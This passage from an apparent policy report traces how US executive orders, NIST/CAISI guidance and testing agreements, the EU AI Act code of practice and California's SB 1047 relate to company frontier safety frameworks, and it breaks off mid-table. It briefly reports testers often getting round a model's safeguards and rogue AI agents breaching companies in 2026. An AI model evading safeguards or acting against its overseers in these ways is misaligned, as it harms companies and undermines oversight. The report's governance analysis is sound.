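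Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that Trump's order may not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". They add that a developer that does not take part may still be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. The order's trigger is closer to the companies' frameworks than Biden's was, because it depends on a model's tested ability rather than the compute used to train it.

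The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. Representative Don Beyer, quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review. The Congressional Research Service also says that the administration has used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities.

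Officials finalised the voluntary testing arrangements by 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released them when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The accord describes what controls companies should have, which Biden's 2023 order did not, but it has no binding requirements like the order's disclosure duties.

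Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility that laws or regulations would later codify its measures. On 3 December, they and the chairs of Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites a Semafor report. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

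## The US AI Safety Institute's guidance and testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their most capable models, and tested models that companies agreed to share. It was part of NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST cannot fine a company or stop a product, so developers could ignore the institute's guidance and refuse to share their models.

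Companies may still write their documents to fit such guidance, because it shows what officials consider good practice and might later require. Binding rules can also refer to it. Biden's 2023 executive order tied the reporting of red-team results to NIST guidance, and California's SB 1047 would have required developers to consider it. After an accident, a court might judge whether a developer had been careless by comparing its precautions with the guidance.

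### The 2024 draft and the frameworks before it

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024. The draft set seven objectives, and for each one it suggested practices and listed documents a developer could share to show what it had done.

The institute cited all four frameworks published by then in its advice on listing threats, so at this stage ideas were passing from the companies to the government.

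To anticipate misuse, the institute asked developers to write "threat profiles", each naming a dangerous capability, the kind of person who might use it and what that person might do with it. It also asked them to estimate how much the model would help compared with other tools, and to forecast its abilities before training by looking at similar models. The frameworks already listed dangerous capabilities, and METR's example of the would-be terrorist is effectively a threat profile.

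For planning, the institute recommended that developers decide what level of misuse risk is unacceptable for each threat profile, weighing it against the model's benefits. This is a risk threshold, unlike the capability thresholds in the frameworks. A model might be able to explain a dangerous procedure and still add little risk if attackers have better sources or cannot get the materials. A risk threshold accounts for this but is much harder to apply, and the institute acknowledged that the link between a measured capability and real harm is often unclear.

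The objective of preventing theft is the closest to the earlier frameworks. Under the guidance, if a model is safe only as long as its weights stay secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should "adjust or halt further development" until then. METR had proposed nearly the same rule in September 2023. The advice to limit staff access to the weights matches the White House commitments of July 2023 and Anthropic's policy.

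The institute went into more detail than the companies had on some aspects of measuring risk. It suggested starting with cheap tests that might show a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to costly ones if the results are unclear. It also suggested that red teams consist of independent outside experts, and that developers allow for any gap between the team's time and resources and a real attacker's. It was vaguer than Anthropic about how often to test, suggesting periodic tests during development if forecasts were uncertain, whereas Anthropic had committed to fixed intervals.

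Under the institute's guidance, developers should release a model only if the remaining risk is within their own limits, and should consider leaving a margin because attackers will keep learning how to get around the safeguards. Similar reasoning underlies Anthropic's promise to pause if a model came close to a level the company was not ready for.

To help developers respond to problems after release, the institute recommended monitoring for misuse, planning responses to incidents, protecting employees who report problems and paying outsiders who find flaws. Its advice on monitoring cited the safety policies six companies had written for the Bletchley summit. It also asked developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their models in good faith, citing an academic proposal for such a "safe harbor".

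To be transparent, developers should publish regular reports, send verified cases of misuse to incident databases, and share their risk practices with independent people who could expose failings publicly.

The guidance and the frameworks also covered different dangers. The guidance included sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, which were not among the risk categories of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But it addressed only deliberate misuse, so it left out the risk of a model copying itself or acting against its developer's wishes without anyone intending harm. All three companies were already testing for some form of dangerous autonomy, though NIST's draft alone gave developers no reason to do so.

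### Comments and the 2025 draft

Industry groups asked for more flexibility. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted the institute to acknowledge how hard misuse risk is to measure, and to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance. It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose comments appear in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), praised the draft but asked the institute to consider systems in which several AI agents interact and misuse can spread from one to another. It also wanted a way to report incidents, although the draft already advised developers to report them to databases.

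The institute released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. More than 70 experts had given feedback, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article updated in 2026 on an AI audit firm's site. The draft keeps the seven objectives but changes much of the advice under them.

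| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Guidelines" | "Voluntary guidelines", which may apply differently depending on a developer's size and resources |
| Risk that counts | Assessed against other tools an attacker could use | Only the additional risk the model introduces, called marginal risk |
| Thresholds | Set an unacceptable level of risk for each threat profile | Match each expected capability to suitable protections |
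| Tests during development | If forecasts are uncertain | During and after training |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |
| Release when risk is not under control | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Last resort in development | Do not develop the model | Delay the model |
| Who should receive details of risk practices | Independent people who can hold the developer to account | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |

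Most of these changes gave developers more freedom, though the advice to halt development if a model might be stolen remained. The change to thresholds is harder to classify. It brought the guidance closer to the companies' frameworks, which already matched capabilities to protections in if-then form, but developers no longer had to state how much risk they would refuse to accept.

The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The institute also partly addressed SIIA's point about measurement by noting that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve fully. Industry comments therefore probably explain some of the loosening. The institute may also have been trying to make the guidance acceptable to the incoming administration.

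Safety advocates got changes they wanted too. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed new guidance for cloud providers, app stores and others in the supply chain, and more detail on when in a model's life developers should do each task. The institute also added long appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, which made the guidance more technically demanding even as the general recommendations became softer.

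### Did the guidance influence later frameworks?

Anthropic's October 2024 revision came out between the institute's two drafts, which makes it useful for tracing influence. In July, the institute had described a threat profile as a capability, an actor and a malicious task. In October, Anthropic promised to map threat models as combinations of actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. In January, the institute expanded its definition to four elements: the actor, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm, how the model's capabilities help with each task, and the harm.

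Anthropic may have taken the idea from the July draft, and the institute may then have taken the extra detail from Anthropic. But security specialists have long described threats in roughly this way, and neither text copies the other's phrasing. The sequence is some evidence of borrowing, but much weaker evidence than the near-verbatim match between Anthropic's policy and the White House commitments.

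Meta's framework of February 2025 also resembles the guidance. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then assesses whether its model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, which is close to the institute's use of threat profiles and marginal risk. But Meta and the institute could easily have both taken the idea of marginal risk from the debate over open models. Meta releases the weights of many of its models, and supporters of open models were already arguing for judging them by marginal risk before the institute's first draft. Both of the institute's drafts cite a 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, and the second cites it when introducing the term "marginal risk".

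### The August 2024 testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would evaluate the models' capabilities and risks and work with the companies on ways to reduce them.

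The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute therefore could not demand access to a model that a company chose to withhold, or delay a release if it found something alarming.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the agreements in the context of a growing push for regulation, including California's bill, which the state legislature passed the same week. A company facing a binding state law had an obvious reason to show it was cooperating with federal testers. But both companies had promised in July 2023 to involve independent experts in their tests, so they might have signed the agreements even without the bill.

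The American institute and its British counterpart published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models before release but published the results afterwards. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, which overlap heavily with the companies' own risk categories. Testers also tried to get round the Claude model's safeguards and often succeeded. The institutes mainly compared each model with earlier ones and did not judge whether it had crossed a threshold in its developer's framework.

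About seven weeks after signing the testing agreement, Anthropic promised to notify the government of models that needed stronger protection. The agreement is a plausible reason for the promise, because by then Anthropic had a regular contact in government, and it would have been awkward for the testers to learn of such a model from the press.

Google DeepMind had no such agreement with the institute at the time. Yet in its February 2025 revision, it too said that it aimed to inform government authorities, in its case if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A developer evidently did not need a testing agreement to write such a clause. Both companies also promised only to tell officials about dangers they had found themselves, not to let officials look for dangers. The agreements seem to have changed how the companies tested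 their models more than what they wrote in their frameworks.

### From safety institute to standards center

NIST accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, although Trump had revoked the executive order behind it in January. Organisations still responded, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025).

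In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had long been imposed in the name of national security, and made the center the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. He also directed it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The institute's guidance was still an active project in August 2025, according to Werner, but it remained a draft, so developers who wrote frameworks in this period had no final version to follow.

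The testing agreements continued after the institute was renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

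CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under the updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering stricter oversight, including a requirement that new models be cleared before release. Developers had also agreed to voluntary tests in August 2024 while the government was discussing compulsory testing.

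In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the administration finalised the voluntary tests under Trump's June order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

The center changed its name again in the autumn, after Trump officially replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage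 the center.

According to an Associated Press investigation, by November staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The investigation also reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). In 2024, outsiders could compare the government's results for Claude and o1 with what their developers reported. Without published results, they can no longer use the center's tests to check whether a company is applying its framework honestly.

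## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the severe risks those models could cause across the EU. The Act gives few details, but a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, provides more. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to adopt a frontier safety framework and show it to a regulator. The duties on these models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

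### The 2023 negotiation

The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 as a kind of product safety law. It sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and did not make clear how to classify a model with thousands of uses. The European Parliament tried to fill this gap in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Its text would have required providers of "foundation models", meaning broadly capable models trained on large amounts of data, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts, document the risks they could not remove, and register their models in an EU database. These duties covered every foundation model, however capable, and set no thresholds at which a developer had to strengthen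 its safeguards.

Developers had lobbied against duties of this kind before Parliament voted. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time published in June 2023, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and described the safeguards it already used against misuse. Time also reported that Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that applied a model to a high-risk use, rather than on the company that built it.

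In November 2023, when negotiations between Parliament and the member states were nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Signing up would be voluntary, but the rules would bind companies that did, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. The three governments, quoted by TechInformed, argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology.

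The European model developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had pressed for this outcome. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that regulating applications would be enough, because the companies building them would demand trustworthy models from their suppliers.

The three governments offered little in place of binding duties. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, developers would publish technical data sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. The reported proposal fell far short of a frontier safety framework such as the policy Anthropic had published two months earlier. It had no tests for dangerous capabilities and no conditions for holding a model back. If developers were using frameworks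 to forestall EU law in 2023, the most prominent proposal for self-regulation did not include them. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against the plan.

The negotiators' agreement of 8–9 December was a compromise. Parliament got binding duties, but the heaviest applied only to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but companies could still use codes to show that they were complying with the law. Companies would therefore have a large part in deciding what the duties meant in practice, and those that already had frameworks could offer them as a model.

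### Articles 55 and 56

Article 55 places four duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes above a set amount of training compute. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, from the model's development as well as its release and use;
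- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

Article 55 does not mention a framework, capability thresholds or conditions for pausing. A provider can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (quoted in Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

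Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose its own common rules. This gave the companies a reason to help finish a code they could accept. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must assess whether a code covers the Act's duties. The Commission may then formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU.

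A code offers less protection than a standard would. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### From first draft to final text

Drafting of the code began in autumn 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the work, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Drafts followed in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

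The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, a researcher on AI governance. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, as well as difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

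Some of the code's demands narrowed during drafting. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft, the compulsory list had shrunk to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The final text mentions discrimination only as an example of a risk to consider. Two of the four compulsory risks were on the list that companies had volunteered to test for in the White House commitments of July 2023. Most of that list, including self-replication and control of physical systems, entered European law through Recital 110 of the Act, on which the drafters relied. The recital's wording is close to that of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023.

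The drafters also changed how they described security. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for companies based on the third draft, set a minimum of "SL3", the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Instead of setting this level as the target, the final code requires protection against insiders and against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. RAND describes the attackers at its third level in nearly the same terms, so much of the substance stayed the same.

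### How the code turns a framework into a required document

A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". The developer must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year, record any failure to follow it, and explain every update in a changelog.

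To identify risks, the developer must assess the four compulsory ones and search for others, drawing on examples that range from major accidents to threats to privacy and democratic processes. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could happen. Company frameworks already covered weapons and cyberattacks, and most covered some form of autonomy, but they usually did not include an open-ended search or consider fundamental rights.

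To analyse the risks, the developer tests the model, trying at least as hard to draw out its abilities as a likely attacker would. The drafters suggest that testers usually need at least 20 business days. METR found similar promises about drawing out abilities in seven of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. The code goes further by requiring the developer to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the risk itself. The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

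Of the steps in the code, deciding whether risks are acceptable draws the most on the companies' earlier frameworks. For each risk the code requires it to assess, the developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's risk grades had worked in roughly this way since 2023. The code adds a safety margin for error and a forecast of when the developer expects to reach the next tier. The developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. In 2023, METR had proposed much the same condition for pausing, but not every company adopted it.

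The code requires safeguards against misuse to withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. Its security measures include encrypting model weights, limiting access to them and checking staff backgrounds. These measures are much more specific than the promises about weights that eleven of the twelve companies had made. They do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

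Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report contains all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report every six months. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to ten for a death. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised to notify governments of certain dangerous models, but neither had committed to providing nearly this much information.

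The code requires a developer to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove commercially sensitive material. In this respect the code is weaker than the practice it grew out of, since the frameworks were public from the start.

The company must assign different people to oversee risk management, own the risks, monitor the work and give assurance that it is adequate. The executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these arrangements to best practice in other safety-critical industries, so the drafters had sources besides the AI companies.

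### Good practice or the companies' own rules

The chairs and vice-chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. On this view, the companies had found a sensible way to manage poorly understood risks, and the experts kept what worked, added what was missing and gave a regulator access to the results. A regulator in 2024 would have had little else to build on, because hardly anyone outside the companies had tested such models for these dangers.

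Critics thought the companies had too much control over the process. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions separate workshops for providers, in addition to the working groups open to others. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave large developers privileged access to the drafters. When the final text appeared, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

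The code's definitions partly support the critics. "Best practice" means whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so the companies collectively set that baseline. But in many places signatories must meet the "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice, so matching competitors is not enough there.

The companies' discretion over acceptable risk is harder to defend. Each company sets its own risk tiers and decides whether its model's risks are acceptable. It has to justify these choices to the AI Office, but the code sets no level of risk that would be too high. The claim that companies wrote their own rules is therefore largely right about acceptable risk, though it is wrong about most of the procedure, where the requirements for outside evaluators, incident deadlines and separated roles go well beyond what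 companies had volunteered. The AI Office can still challenge a company's decision that a risk is acceptable, so how much discretion companies have in practice depends heavily on how the office uses its powers.

### Who signed and who refused

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the full code, which did not include DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers. Many of the signatories are too small to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not affect them in practice.

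Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The company said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter may have been easier to accept because xAI already had a draft framework.

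Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta objected to the code's version of the obligations, but it was evidently willing to have a safety framework, since it had published its own five months earlier and revised it in July.

Companies had practical reasons to sign, whatever they thought of the text. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission expects other providers to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code item by item, so a company that refuses to sign may still end up measuring itself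 against the code. These providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### What is enforceable in December 2026

The duties in Article 55 are fully enforceable for models released since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

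The AI Office can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes informal talks with providers, called "technical compliance dialogues", as the Commission's first choice. These talks began in 2025, and the Commission can use its formal powers if they fail. The code remains voluntary, so a fine would be for breaching the Act, but a signatory's failure to follow the code would be an obvious starting point for an investigation.

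The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

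Staffing limits what the office can check. The office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 working on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The code's chairs had wanted a safety unit of 100. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

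### Influence while the duties were only expected

The expected Act seems to have had little effect on the content of the frameworks published in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's first policy acknowledged EU proposals but did not follow Parliament's, the one then under discussion. Parliament wanted developers to address risks to fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made none of these a risk category. All three frameworks centred on thresholds and matching safeguards, which Parliament's text did not include.

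The December 2023 agreement may have given companies a reason to publish their safety frameworks early. It left the details to a code of practice that had not yet been written, so companies could try to influence the code rather than wait to comply with it. This is plausible, but the same order of events would be expected if the companies had ignored the EU.

The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 are a better test of the code's influence, because two drafts of it were available by then. The drafts required a framework and listed manipulation among the risks, but none of the three companies made manipulation a category, and Meta also left out loss of control. The companies' promise in Seoul to publish by the Paris summit explains the timing better than the code does, and it also explains why the frameworks could be much less thorough than the drafts.

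Influence in the opposite direction is much easier to see. The code's drafters took the framework itself, the capability tiers, and the rule against proceeding without adequate safeguards from documents and proposals that already existed in 2023.

### Influence since 2025

The final code gave developers a detailed text to match. The risks it requires them to address offer a convenient test of whether they did, because manipulation was missing from most frameworks. The table uses METR's December 2025 comparison, with revision dates from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) where it gives them. All seven frameworks also cover cyberattacks.

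| Developer | Framework dated | Signed safety chapter | Weapons | Autonomy or loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | All four types | Automated AI research | Not listed |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | All four types | Advanced autonomy | Not listed |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Yes | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement | Not listed |
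| Anthropic | May 2025 | Yes | All four types | Autonomous AI research | Not listed |
| Meta | July 2025 | No | Biological and chemical | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI | August 2025 | Yes | All four types | Loss of control | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Yes | All four types | Misalignment and AI research | Listed |

Google DeepMind's revision is the one most likely to have been directly influenced by the code. It added "harmful manipulation", the code's name for the risk, about ten weeks after the final text appeared. But the company's earlier work could also explain the addition, because its researchers had been testing models for persuasion since at least 2024.

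OpenAI, by contrast, removed risks from its framework while the code was being drafted. Its 2023 framework had tracked persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025, a month after the code's third draft listed manipulation and the same four types of weapon, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and narrowed its weapons category to biological and chemical threats. It signed the code three months later.

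However, the public frameworks probably understate the code's effect, because the AI Office receives unredacted documents and a company can meet the code's requirements in a compliance document that it never publishes in full. Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance framework. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. This is what one would expect if OpenAI were fitting its existing practices to the code's headings, though it may have changed some practices in the process.

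The code has more clearly changed the work of METR, which had designed the original policies. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), the August edition of its template, draws mainly on the final code and secondarily on METR's comparison of company frameworks. METR was now helping companies write policies based on a regulator's text, though two years earlier it had hoped that regulators would learn from the companies' policies.

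Since 2025, the code has therefore had the most influence on what developers must tell officials, how soon, and who inside the company is responsible. It has had less visible effect on developers' public commitments. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, although as a signatory it had agreed to continue developing a model only if the risks were acceptable. The two positions are compatible because the code lets Anthropic decide, in the first instance, which risks are acceptable.

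## California's SB 1047 and its safety and security protocol

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol", which was nearly the same as a frontier safety framework. The California legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

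### The outline bill of September 2023

State senator Scott Wiener first published the idea as SB 294, an "intent bill" that outlined a future law so that he could collect comments before drafting it. According to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the proposal would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling". Each lab would give the state a plan describing which risks it tested for, how it would improve the tests, what it would do if it saw warning signs, and when it would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities to a model. A reviewing body would assess the plans and conduct audits where necessary.

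These are the main elements of a responsible scaling policy, but no company had published one when Time magazine reported on the bill on 13 September 2023. Anthropic released its policy six days later, and METR published its general proposal about two weeks after the Time report.

The most likely explanation is a shared source. Wiener consulted the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team was also advising Anthropic. Anthropic had probably been drafting its policy since June, so SB 294 probably did not prompt it. Anthropic may still have had the bill in mind when it mentioned American policy proposals in the policy.

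ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the bill in Wiener's press release. He argued that by requiring such policies California could hold labs accountable "without meaningfully slowing down innovation". Christiano, one of the main designers of these policies, therefore supported a legal requirement before the first one appeared, and before critics prompted METR's October statement that such policies should not replace regulation.

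### Models and harms in the final text

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "covered model" as one whose training passed a compute threshold and used more than $100 million worth of computing. The definition also includes models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) on a large enough scale, at a cost of more than $10 million. A developer's duties extended to copies and lightly modified versions of its model.

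The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harms", of which it lists four:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

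A harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The first three harms correspond to the weapons, cyber and autonomy categories that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using.

### The protocol item by item

The bill required a developer to have its protocol in place before training a covered model. Section 22603 lists nine things the protocol must do, and most of them correspond to one of the five components METR proposed in 2023.

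| Item | What the protocol had to do | Closest METR component |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care | Protections |
| (B) | State its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check compliance | Accountability |
| (C) | Identify tests for whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Evaluation |
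| (D) | Describe how the tests assess the risks of later modifications | Evaluation |
| (E) | Describe how the tests address the danger of someone using the model to modify models or create another covered model | Evaluation |
| (F) | Describe how the developer will meet its obligations under the bill | None |
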